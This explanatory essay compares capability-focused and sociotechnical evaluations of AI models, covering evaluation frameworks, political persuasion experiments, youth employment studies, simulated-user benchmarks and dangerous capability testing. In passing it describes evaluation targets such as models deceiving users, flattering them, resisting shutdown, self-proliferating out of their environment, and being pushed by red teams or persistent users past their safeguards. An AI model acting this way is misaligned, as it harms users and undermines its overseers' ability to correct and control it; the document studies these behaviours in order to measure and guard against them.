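# Sociotechnical and Capability-Focused Evaluations of AI Models: Which Should Come First?

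## What does each kind of evaluation measure, and what exactly is being ranked?

AI evaluation means measuring how a system performs or what effects it has. Developers run evaluations while building a model and again before releasing it. Academic groups, specialist testing organisations and government institutes run others, sometimes long after release. The results appear in the documents that developers publish with a model (model cards or system cards), and they inform decisions about whether to release it and, increasingly, regulation.

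The most common kind of evaluation tests a model by itself. The evaluator gives it a set of questions or tasks and scores its output. In other evaluations, researchers observe what happens when patients, students or programmers use a model, or they track how its spread affects jobs, news or electricity demand. These approaches need different staff and cost very different amounts, and nobody has the resources to do all of both, so developers, funders and governments disagree about which should come first. "Capability", "sociotechnical" and "come first" each have more than one meaning, which makes the disagreement harder to state.

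### Capabilities and propensities

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes exploratory evaluation, such as open-ended probing of a system, from directed evaluation. In a directed evaluation, the evaluator picks a target (such as a risk of harm), turns it into something observable, measures it, and then judges the result against a standard such as "fair" or "safe enough". The evaluator makes value judgments in the first and last steps. Someone who measures social bias by counting how often a model pairs occupations with a gender has already decided where bias does harm. Anyone who ranks evaluations is therefore partly ranking harms, intentionally or not.

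The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A capability evaluation tests the model and its technical components for these abilities, without involving users. Evaluators usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring, which lets them compare models. The conditions matter because the same model can score differently with better prompts, more computing time or access to tools. Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into getting a model to show its full ability.

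*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) limits capability evaluations to what systems can and cannot do. It excludes "impact evaluations", which typically have human subjects and treat the AI's help as an intervention and measure its effect, much as a clinical trial does with a drug.

A dangerous capability evaluation uses the same methods to test only for abilities that could contribute to severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including offensive hacking, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to break out of its environment and copy itself elsewhere. The paper defines "extreme" as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption to the social and political order, such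 as a war between states.

Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do, which may differ from what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues call the safety-relevant ones "alignment evaluations". Their examples include tests of whether a model resists being shut down and whether it withstands malicious users' attempts to access its dangerous capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) also includes milder tendencies, such as stereotyping, toxic language and sycophancy (flattering users). It describes a system that can assign staff to tasks in the most productive way but favours one gender or age group when it does so. A test of scheduling skill alone could miss that tendency.

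The two properties also behave differently mathematically. A standard model from psychological testing gives the probability that a test-taker succeeds on a task as

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply the odds change around that difficulty. When ability equals difficulty the probability is one half, and more ability never lowers it. Propensities do not work this way, because a model can have too much of a tendency as well as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, and $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5. An overcautious model takes the first offer and a reckless one the last, so only a model in the band between them chooses well. To capture this they multiply two curves:

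P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the acceptable band, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle. As b₂ goes to infinity, the second factor goes to 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability.

They tried this on six families of language models, shifting each model's tendencies in both directions, and found that capability and propensity together predicted performance better than either did separately. The four traits they measured were low-stakes: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to make claims beyond the model's knowledge. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds further traits from psychometric work on AI. Whether the approach extends to rare and dangerous behaviour is a separate question. Evaluators usually run propensity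 tests, like capability tests, on the model alone, so both fall on the same side of the dispute over which evaluations should come first.

### The three-layer framework

Weidinger and colleagues sort evaluations by what they examine, in three layers that progressively add context.

The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including its outputs, training data, content filters and energy use. This is broader than the word "capability" suggests, and it includes tests of tendencies rather than abilities, such as how often a model produces stereotypes. The human interaction layer covers people who use a system or encounter its outputs. Researchers ask whether the system works for these people, whether it works better for some groups than for others, and whether it has side effects such as excessive reliance on its answers. The systemic impact layer covers the larger structures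 around the system, such as labour markets, public institutions and the natural environment. The structure can be as small as a clinic, where researchers might study an AI tool's effect on care.

The main worked example is misinformation. At the capability layer, evaluators mostly test factuality. They check a model's statements against Wikipedia or a database of facts, or see whether each statement traces back to a reliable source. The TruthfulQA benchmark uses open-ended questions to measure how often a model repeats falsehoods it learned by imitating human writing. But factuality is a poor measure of how misleading an output is. A video of a cat scuba diving is false but unlikely to fool anyone, while a genuine photograph attached to a false claim can fool many people. Evaluators can also rate how realistic an output looks or how politically charged its subject is, but these ratings still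 assess only the output.

Evaluations at the human interaction layer measure how a model's outputs affect people. Some studies measure deception by testing whether participants can tell synthetic content from human-made content, and false content from true. Others measure persuasion, meaning whether exposure changes what people believe or how they act. Weidinger and colleagues cite several studies in which AI-generated misinformation deceived people more easily than human-written misinformation did. They also note that labelling some items "fake", a popular remedy, may lead readers to trust unlabelled items more, including false ones. A test of the model's outputs could not detect this effect. Because the evidence they cite for it comes from earlier work on misinformation, they ask researchers to test it again for generative AI.

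At the systemic layer, evaluators study effects on whole populations, such as whether trust in the news media has fallen as synthetic content spread, and how much of what people read is synthetic. One cited study compared activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, between places with different levels of access to a generative AI system. Researchers can forecast such effects, but they can measure them only once many people use the technology.

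After an AI-generated image spread on Twitter in May 2023, several news outlets reported an explosion at the Pentagon that had not happened, and the US stock market briefly dropped. A capability test could have rated the image's realism, but not the newsrooms' credulity or the traders' reaction, because those were not properties of the model.

*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), a shorter account of the framework, treats the boundaries between layers as a matter of degree. The full paper describes the layers as "not ordered by importance nor in any chronological order" and capability evaluation as "critical, but insufficient". The dispute is about how the capability layer should rank against the human interaction and systemic impact layers.

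### The ambiguity of "sociotechnical"

*A Decentralized Approach towards Responsible AI in Social Ecosystems* (2021) traces the word "sociotechnical" to studies of labour in English coal mines after the Second World War. It describes an approach that simultaneously seeks good outcomes for the task and for the people doing it.

Some writers on AI use the term "sociotechnical" to make a claim about what safety is. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) uses it to describe behaviour that emerges when technical and social components interact. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) goes further, holding that safety is a property only of the whole assembly of technology, people and organisations, so a claim about the safety of a component without a context of use is "merely technical artifice". On this view, a capability test measures something other than safety.

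Weidinger and colleagues apply the word "sociotechnical" to their entire framework, including its capability layer. In that sense, sociotechnical evaluation contains capability evaluation, so it makes little sense to ask which should come first. The word is also used more loosely for evaluations of social harms, such as bias or loss of privacy, however the evaluator tests for them. The ranking is a real choice only if "sociotechnical evaluation" means an evaluation that includes people or institutions, which covers the framework's human interaction and systemic impact layers.

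"Systemic" also has conflicting meanings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, rather than directly from what a model can do. The European Union's AI Act uses it for risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which is nearly the opposite. A company may therefore assess "systemic risk" under EU law without ever carrying out a systemic impact evaluation as the three-layer framework defines it.

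### Which harm, and which method

Much of the confusion comes from treating two separate choices as one. Evaluators choose whether to study everyday social harms or extreme harms, and whether to study the model alone or with people using it. All four combinations exist.

| | Model alone | Model in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyday social harm** | Bias benchmark: how often does the model link certain jobs with one gender? | Study of emotional dependence: do people who talk to a companion chatbot for months become lonelier or withdraw from friends? |
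| **Extreme risk** | Hacking benchmark: can the model find and exploit flaws in software? | Laboratory uplift study: do novices complete risky laboratory procedures better with the model's help than without it? |

Evaluations fall into more than two of these cells, because a person worried about bias may want benchmarks and a person worried about bioweapons may want user studies. For example, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) surveys evaluations of "social impact", including bias, privacy and environmental cost. It covers only the "base level", meaning properties that evaluators can assess without knowing how anyone will use the model, and excludes effects on people and society. Most of the tests it covers therefore belong in the column for the model alone, even though their subject is social.

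The uplift study is the opposite case. Researchers give one group the model and compare its performance with a baseline, such as a group with only the internet. The difference is the model's contribution, which depends partly on how well participants ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the instructions themselves. A safety team that moves money from a set of biology questions to an uplift study has shifted towards sociotechnical evaluation without changing its view of which harms matter most.

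The evaluation method also matters for everyday harms such as emotional dependence. Companion apps have tens of millions of users, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small share of these users show patterns of increased loneliness and reduced social engagement. A benchmark could count how often a chatbot flatters users or urges them to stay, but it could not show whether any of them had stopped seeing friends.

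The two choices are not fully independent, though. Shevlane and colleagues excluded "structural" risks, which depend especially heavily on how AI interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. And uplift studies of extreme risks have to use safer substitute tasks, because researchers can't let volunteers attempt a real attack.

### Four meanings of "priority"

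Saying that one kind of evaluation should "come first" can mean that it should happen earlier, get more resources, have more influence over a release, or have priority under the law. The ranking can differ across these senses. For example, a person could consistently want capability tests to run first and be able to stop a release, but want most new money to go to studies of users.

Capability tests can come first in time because an evaluator can run them as soon as a model exists, whereas a study of users needs something for them to use. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, calls for developers to run lighter tests during development, complete a full risk assessment at least before the model goes on the market, and monitor it afterwards. The order can vary, since economists can study a comparable older technology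 before a model is finished, and evaluators can retest a model's abilities years after release. Weidinger and colleagues see a trade-off between early evaluation, which can do more to shape a technology, and late evaluation, which gives more accurate information about it.

It is harder to tell from outside which kind of evaluation gets more money and staff. Counting published evaluations would be misleading, because an automated benchmark is cheap to repeat and a long study that places researchers in a hospital is not. A developer could publish fifty benchmark scores and one user study and have spent more on the study. It also matters whose budget we mean. Weidinger and Isaac consider model developers well placed to test capabilities, application developers and designated public authorities to assess effects on users, and broader public stakeholders to assess effects on society. If that division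 is right, a developer that spends mostly on capability tests might be doing its proper share of a balanced effort, provided somebody else pays for the rest.

An evaluation's weight in a release decision depends on whether its results can stop a launch. Under the EU Code, as Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises it, developers make go/no-go decisions based on whether they judge the systemic risks acceptable. Many companies also make if-then commitments, which are promises to take a set action if a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and such frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments. A cheap test can stop a launch even when an expensive programme of user research has no formal bearing on the decision.

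Legal obligation concerns what a developer must do, regardless of its preferences. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may ignore the Code and show compliance in another way, but that the Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, with enforcement due a year later. Developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. This list prioritizes certain harms but does not by itself settle how to assess them, and the Code calls for both model evaluations and monitoring after release.

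## How is a sociotechnical evaluation carried out?

A sociotechnical evaluation starts with the choice of a harm, because "the effect of AI on people" is too broad to measure. Weidinger and colleagues merged earlier lists of AI risks into six areas:

- Representation and toxicity harms. Example: an image generator shows only Christian churches when a user asks for "a house of worship".
- Misinformation harms. Example: people in a courtroom dismiss genuine video evidence as synthetic.
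- Information and safety harms. Example: a model leaks somebody's address and credit card details.
- Malicious use. Example: a fraudster uses AI to imitate the voice of someone the victim trusts.
- Human autonomy and integrity harms. Example: a chatbot wins a person's trust and then nudges them into unsafe behaviour.
- Socioeconomic and environmental harms. Example: illustrators and sound designers face lower pay and less secure work.

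Each area is still much too broad for a single study. The area of human autonomy and integrity, for instance, covers deepfakes made without the subject's consent, manipulation, and the loss of skills from relying too much on AI.

### From a harm to a result

Evaluators can't observe "manipulation" or "inequality" directly, so they have to choose an observable proxy, a step researchers call operationalisation. The choice depends on the layer. For dangerous information, Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing at the capability layer whether a model can output harmful biological information. At the human interaction layer, researchers could measure how likely people are to assemble a dangerous compound by accident while following a model's instructions, or how much difficulty someone with bad intentions has. At the systemic layer, they could model how a new biohazard might spread.

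A poorly chosen measure undermines the rest of the evaluation. One measure of stereotyping scored how strongly a model associated certain pairs of words, but some pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a high score didn't show that the model was prejudiced. This is a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. A measure can also work well in one setting but not in another.

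Next, the evaluator chooses participants, who should resemble the people the question is about. They often don't, because volunteers for behavioural experiments tend to be white, educated and from rich democracies. A chatbot that works well for them may work badly for others.

The evaluator also needs a comparison group, like the baseline group in an uplift study. If Ȳ is the average outcome in a group, the estimated effect is

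effect = Ȳ(with AI) − Ȳ(comparison).

The meaning of this number depends on what the comparison group did. If that group had no help, the number measures the chatbot's total effect. If it used a search engine, a leaflet or a human adviser, the number measures how much the chatbot adds to what people already have, which is usually less.

The last step is to judge the result against a standard, but often there isn't one. For example, an evaluator might find that a chatbot shifts opinions by nine points. Developers seldom publish their user tests, so the evaluator may have no results from earlier systems to compare this with. There may also be no agreed limit above which the shift is unacceptable.

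### The main methods

In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people to use a model or not, or to use different versions of it. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the model. Researchers have used this design with patients, laboratory novices and programmers, among others. Tighter control over the setting lets researchers be surer about the cause, but it also makes the setting less like ordinary use.

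Some effects take weeks or months to appear, so researchers have to follow the same people over time. For example, heavy use of a technology might make people feel isolated, but only between sessions, after a one-hour experiment would have ended. Long-term studies can also pick up lasting benefits. Researchers found that people who had practised the board game Go with an AI teacher later played with a different level of skill and in a different style.

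A field test or pilot puts the system into a real hospital, office or school. Researchers may watch staff at work and interview them, which can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. One such study found that a non-generative AI system amplified discrimination in a particular police force. Field tests are realistic, but they expose real people to a system whose safety is still in question, and their results can mislead when the technology spreads. For example, a job applicant who uses AI to write a better letter gains an advantage that may disappear once every applicant does the same.

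Usage records show what people do with a system, as opposed to what its designers intended. They can cover enough people to reveal effects too small for an experiment to detect, but they rarely establish causes. If the heaviest users of a companion chatbot are lonely, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. Researchers often combine records with surveys or interviews for this reason.

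Economic studies compare occupations, companies or regions using data such as payrolls. Sometimes a policy change gives only one group access to a technology, which comes close to an experiment. Before a technology spreads, economists can only forecast its effects, for instance by matching what AI can do against the tasks in each job. This shows which jobs are exposed to AI, but not whether workers will become more productive or lose their jobs.

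### Human interaction: the political persuasion experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), one of the largest human interaction evaluations so far, tested whether chatbots can change people's political opinions. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three online experiments with 76,977 British adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and *Science* later published the work.

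Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with a language model, and then rated the statements again. The researchers had told the model to argue for a position on one of 707 issues. People in the control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants had to talk for at least two turns and received the same fee if they stopped there, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

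The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with the control group. OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to find out where the persuasive power came from:

| What changed | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points |
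|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used in training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | +3.5 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 |

The second row reflects differences in post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. In their own post-training, the researchers trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the one predicted to be most persuasive was sent. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, as much as the older version of GPT-4o achieved. A rule that applied only to the largest models would not cover a persuasive system like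 this.

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to rely on information. To test whether the models persuaded people by misleading them, the researchers told one model to make things up. It made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The number of claims seems to have mattered more than their falsehood, and accuracy fell as the number rose.

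Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. These effects are large, but they apply to people who had agreed to a conversation. It is unclear whether many people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot, and the researchers consider this perhaps the most important limit on their findings. If only one voter in twenty did so, an effect of 9.4 points would shift average opinion by less than half a point. The experiments also measured stated opinions, not votes.

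Still, without participants the researchers would not have known which conversations changed anyone's mind, and predictions based on some well-known theories of persuasion would have been wrong. The plain instruction to be persuasive worked better than two techniques from the research literature, moral reframing (presenting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences before arguing).

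### Systemic impact: young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers can't randomly assign a country to have AI, so studies of systemic impact have to find comparison groups in existing data. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined whether AI is reducing employment in the United States. They used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many American employers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month.

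This systemic study ranked occupations by exposure to AI, using ratings of how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by language models. It therefore depends on an estimate of what models can do, which was produced with the help of GPT-4. The study then divided the occupations into five groups and followed employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. To express the gap as a single number, the researchers asked how far employment in the exposed jobs stood below where it would have been had it kept pace:

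1 − (0.89 / 1.10) ≈ 0.19, or 19%.

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses from AI. The gap for young workers came mainly from reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

Factors other than AI might explain the weaker employment of young workers in occupations more exposed to AI. Interest rates rose sharply in the same period, technology firms cut back, and people can do many of the exposed jobs from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for several of these factors. The table shows how much worse employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, for two samples of firms.

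| Adjusted for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates and remote work changes the gap little, but adjusting for education removes at least half of it. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap is too uncertain to distinguish from zero in either sample. Jobs exposed to AI tend to need degrees, so it is hard to tell whether AI reduced hiring in those jobs or the market for young graduates worsened for other reasons. Adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect, if AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn at university. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests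 that education is not the whole explanation.

Timing is another problem, because exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the diagnosis in the 2025 version of the study is flawed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was not just a return to normal.

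Their best evidence that AI played a role comes from usage records. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people use its Claude models for, and whether they hand the task over or work on it with the model. Youth employment fell in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over, but did not show the same pattern where they mostly worked with the model. Interest rates would not obviously produce that difference. Even so, the researchers call their results descriptive, not an estimate of what AI caused.

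In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI since the end of 2022, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But the fall in hiring does not by itself show a fall in jobs, because fewer contracts have been ending too, and total employment at firms that report using AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, and Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

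These studies suggest that young people are probably finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI, but it is unclear how much of that is due to AI. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) also concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's effect on total employment, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption of AI remains modest.

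### Cost, small effects and ageing results

The persuasion experiments needed tens of thousands of people partly because some of the effects were small. A common rule of thumb gives the number of participants required in each of two groups as

n ≈ 16s² / d²,

where d is the effect the researchers want to be able to detect and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. With this many participants, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Suppose answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points. Detecting a 10-point effect takes about 100 people per group. Detecting a 1-point effect takes 10,000, and detecting the 0.4-point effect of personal information takes more than 60,000. Researchers can reduce these numbers by taking account of each person's opinion beforehand, but halving the effect still quadruples the sample.

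A tiny effect on each person can matter when hundreds of millions of people use a system, so researchers can't ignore effects just because they are expensive to detect. Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a chatbot worsened the mental health of one user in 10,000, an experiment with 5,000 people would probably include nobody who was affected.

Besides money, studies with people need ethical review, expertise in experimental design and sometimes months of follow-up, and AI developers may not have staff with this experience. Weidinger and colleagues describe a spectrum from long, local studies, which are accurate about one place, to automated benchmarks, which miss much of the context but which developers can rerun whenever they change a model.

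Delay is worst at the systemic layer, where evidence may come too late to change the design of the technology that caused the harm.

It is also difficult to attribute an effect to one model. Researchers can do this in an experiment because they know which model each participant used. The payroll study can't, because it compares occupations by their exposure to language models in general, and its records don't show which employers used AI or which developer's model they used. Even if young workers are losing opportunities, the study gives a regulator little basis for asking any particular developer to act.

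Experiments have the opposite problem, because their results concern specific models that go out of date. The most advanced models in the persuasion experiments were the leading ones of May 2025. A finding about one version of a product may not apply to a later one, since the two versions of GPT-4o that differed by 3.5 points were less than eight months apart. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI could come to exceed even elite human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it now does, about a year after their experiments ended.

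A study's general findings may hold longer than its exact numbers. For example, later models could still persuade better in conversation than through a written message, even if the size of the advantage changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish regularly updated employment indicators, so their results don't depend on data from a single point in time. Regular updates are easier with payroll data, which employers produce anyway, than with experiments that need new participants each time.

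### Combining methods: NIST's ARIA programme

One response to these problems is to test the same system in several ways. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took this approach in ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme it launched in 2024. ARIA has three levels. In model testing, evaluators check whether an application can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, testers try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they would in ordinary life, and the evaluators study what happens.

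The pilot used low-stakes tasks. In one, an application had to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot, a harmless substitute for protecting confidential information. The design is valuable because it compares the levels. A red team may find a weakness that ordinary users never run into, or ordinary users may have trouble with something no attacker would think to try, and testing at only one level can't distinguish these cases.

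### ImpactBench and the simulated user

Another response is to replace the participants with software. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that tests how models behave towards their users. Experts propose behaviours that the research literature links to benefit or harm. For learning, helping a student reason towards a solution counts as good, and doing the task without explanation counts as bad.

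A language model then plays a teenage or adult user in a six-turn conversation with the model under test. Another model reads the transcript and judges whether the behaviour occurred. Using several turns matters because some behaviours, such as encouraging dependence, may become visible only through repetition.

The current version has 809 measures drawn from 26 benchmarks. The researchers applied them to ten leading models in 48,540 conversations, or six per measure for each model. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%.

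Human experts reviewed some of the conversations, and their majority verdict agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. Some agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, kappa is (0.833 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.67, which matches the reported value. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The judge is good enough to be useful, but it disagrees with the experts in about one case in six, so a small difference between two models' scores may not be meaningful.

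ImpactBench can test every new model on hundreds of behaviours without recruiting anyone, which addresses both the cost of evaluations and the ageing of their results. But like most benchmarks of social impact, it belongs to the capability layer, because it doesn't measure effects on real people, such as whether students learn or users become lonelier. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues considered simulated participants too immature to support responsible decisions. Simulations have improved since then, but the judge's agreement with experts shows only that it recognises the behaviours they worry about. Because both assess transcripts, their agreement can't show whether those behaviours affect people as the experts expect.

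The persuasion experiments show why that difference matters. With real participants, personalising arguments added less than half a point, while packing the conversation with claims added several times as much. Many people had expected personalisation to be especially powerful, and a benchmark based on that expectation would have given the worst marks to models that tailored their messages. ImpactBench reduces the risk of measuring the wrong behaviour by requiring contributors to justify their measures, for instance with empirical research, but that research may concern older models or different users. The benchmark is better suited to finding behaviours that deserve a study with people, and to checking whether a new model shows a behaviour that such a study has already linked to harm.

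## Why do many safety researchers and funders put capability evaluations first?

A study of users can detect a harm only after some users have suffered it. Researchers can accept that when the harm is a small change in opinion, but not when it is an epidemic or a disabled power grid. People who worry most about harms on that scale want to know what a model can do before anyone outside the company uses it.

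The standard statement of this view is "Model evaluation for extreme risks" (Shevlane et al., May 2023), which had 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and non-profit organisations. The paper notes that food, drugs, airliners and cars all go through safety assessment, and says that evaluation for extreme risks "should be a priority area for AI safety and governance". Before the paper was published, ARC Evals (later METR) had already tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation ahead of their wider release.

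In 2025 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited researchers to apply for grants to improve capability evaluations. It argued that company promises and other approaches to governing AI increasingly depend on knowing what models can do. Neither the funder nor Shevlane and colleagues dismiss studies with people. The funder is also interested in uplift studies with novices, and Shevlane and colleagues call model evaluation necessary "but *not sufficient*". For both, putting capability tests first mainly means running them earlier and giving them more influence over releases.

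### How a dangerous capability evaluation works

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows the whole procedure. The two names refer to the same model with different safeguards. Among other things, Anthropic examined whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

The evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, the steps they would take, and what currently stops them. Anthropic uses two for these weapons. In CB-1, someone with a basic technical background tries to make a known weapon. In CB-2, the aim is a new kind of weapon, and the main obstacle is a shortage of people with rare expertise. Identifying the obstacle is important because an impressive skill, such as writing excellent biology essays, may not help anyone overcome it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*,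 from the Washington research centre CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm".

Next, the evaluators choose tasks that are safer than the dangerous ones but need some of the same skills, as in uplift studies. Anthropic had separate automated tests for CB-1 and CB-2, as well as evaluations that people carried out. Coefficient Giving prefers tasks that represent bottlenecks in the threat model, and wants benchmarks to include the hardest tasks the threat requires. If a person already has nine of the ten skills needed, a model that supplies those same nine adds little.

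Eliciting a model's full abilities is part of testing them. Anthropic assessed these risks on Mythos 5.1, which it describes as reflecting the model's underlying capabilities, because Fable 5.1 has safeguards that block some requests. A model with safeguards may refuse a task it can do, and someone who steals the model or keeps trying might still get it to do the task. Evaluators can also train the model further for the test. Coefficient Giving cites a study in which extra training improved GPT-4's performance by 26 percentage points.

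Evaluators then need a human baseline, because a score of 60% means little unless we know how people do on the same tasks. The right comparison group depends on the threat model. Novices are the natural choice for CB-1 and specialists for CB-2. In the funding call, the funder often asks for both, with adequate tools, time, training and incentives. Comparing a model with unmotivated volunteers who had no internet access would make it look more capable than it is.

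The evaluators compare the evidence with a capability threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 because it could meaningfully help a person make a known weapon. The company placed it below CB-2, which would require the model to functionally replace rare experts, but did so "with some uncertainty". Staff have to weigh many results, including the model's failures, because no single test settles whether a model has reached either threshold. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 cited persistent weaknesses as a reason to place that model below CB-2 as well. For AI research, the company uses a more numerical threshold, a sustained doubling of the pace of development that is attributable to AI, but applying it still requires an estimate of how fast development would have gone without AI.

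The last step is deciding how to release the models. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5, and limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. The evaluation informed who could use which version, but did not stop a release.

Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself, but METR (2026), an outside group, assessed the model's ability to do AI research. METR had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on tasks such as doing open-ended research and writing a report on it. But METR relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR's work was a useful check on Anthropic's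 reasoning, but it was only partly an independent measurement.

### Harm requires ability

A model that cannot do something cannot cause harm by doing it. Suppose a certain kind of attack is possible only if the model has ability C. The probability of harm by that route is then

P(harm) = P(C) × P(harm | C),

where P(harm | C) is the probability of harm if the model does have the ability. That second factor is very hard to estimate. It depends on who will use the model, what they want, what equipment they have, and how well the police, hospitals or network administrators respond. If P(C) is close to zero, though, the product is close to zero whatever the answers are. Anthropic did not have to estimate how many people want to invent a biological weapon in order to argue that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the experts they would need.

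This makes a good negative result unusually informative, because it covers every possible user, including those nobody has thought of. A positive result is much less conclusive. In such cases, Shevlane and colleagues suggest the cautious rule of treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it does not behave as intended. The developer then needs very strong evidence that its safeguards work and that the model will behave well.

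However, the argument gives little reason to put capability evaluations first for harms that need only ordinary abilities. Every leading chatbot can hold a friendly conversation, so for emotional dependence P(C) is already 1 and the risk depends only on the second factor. Other harms come from a lack of ability, as when a model gives a patient the wrong dose. Shevlane and colleagues left these out of their scope because ordinary tests of accuracy and robustness already address them.

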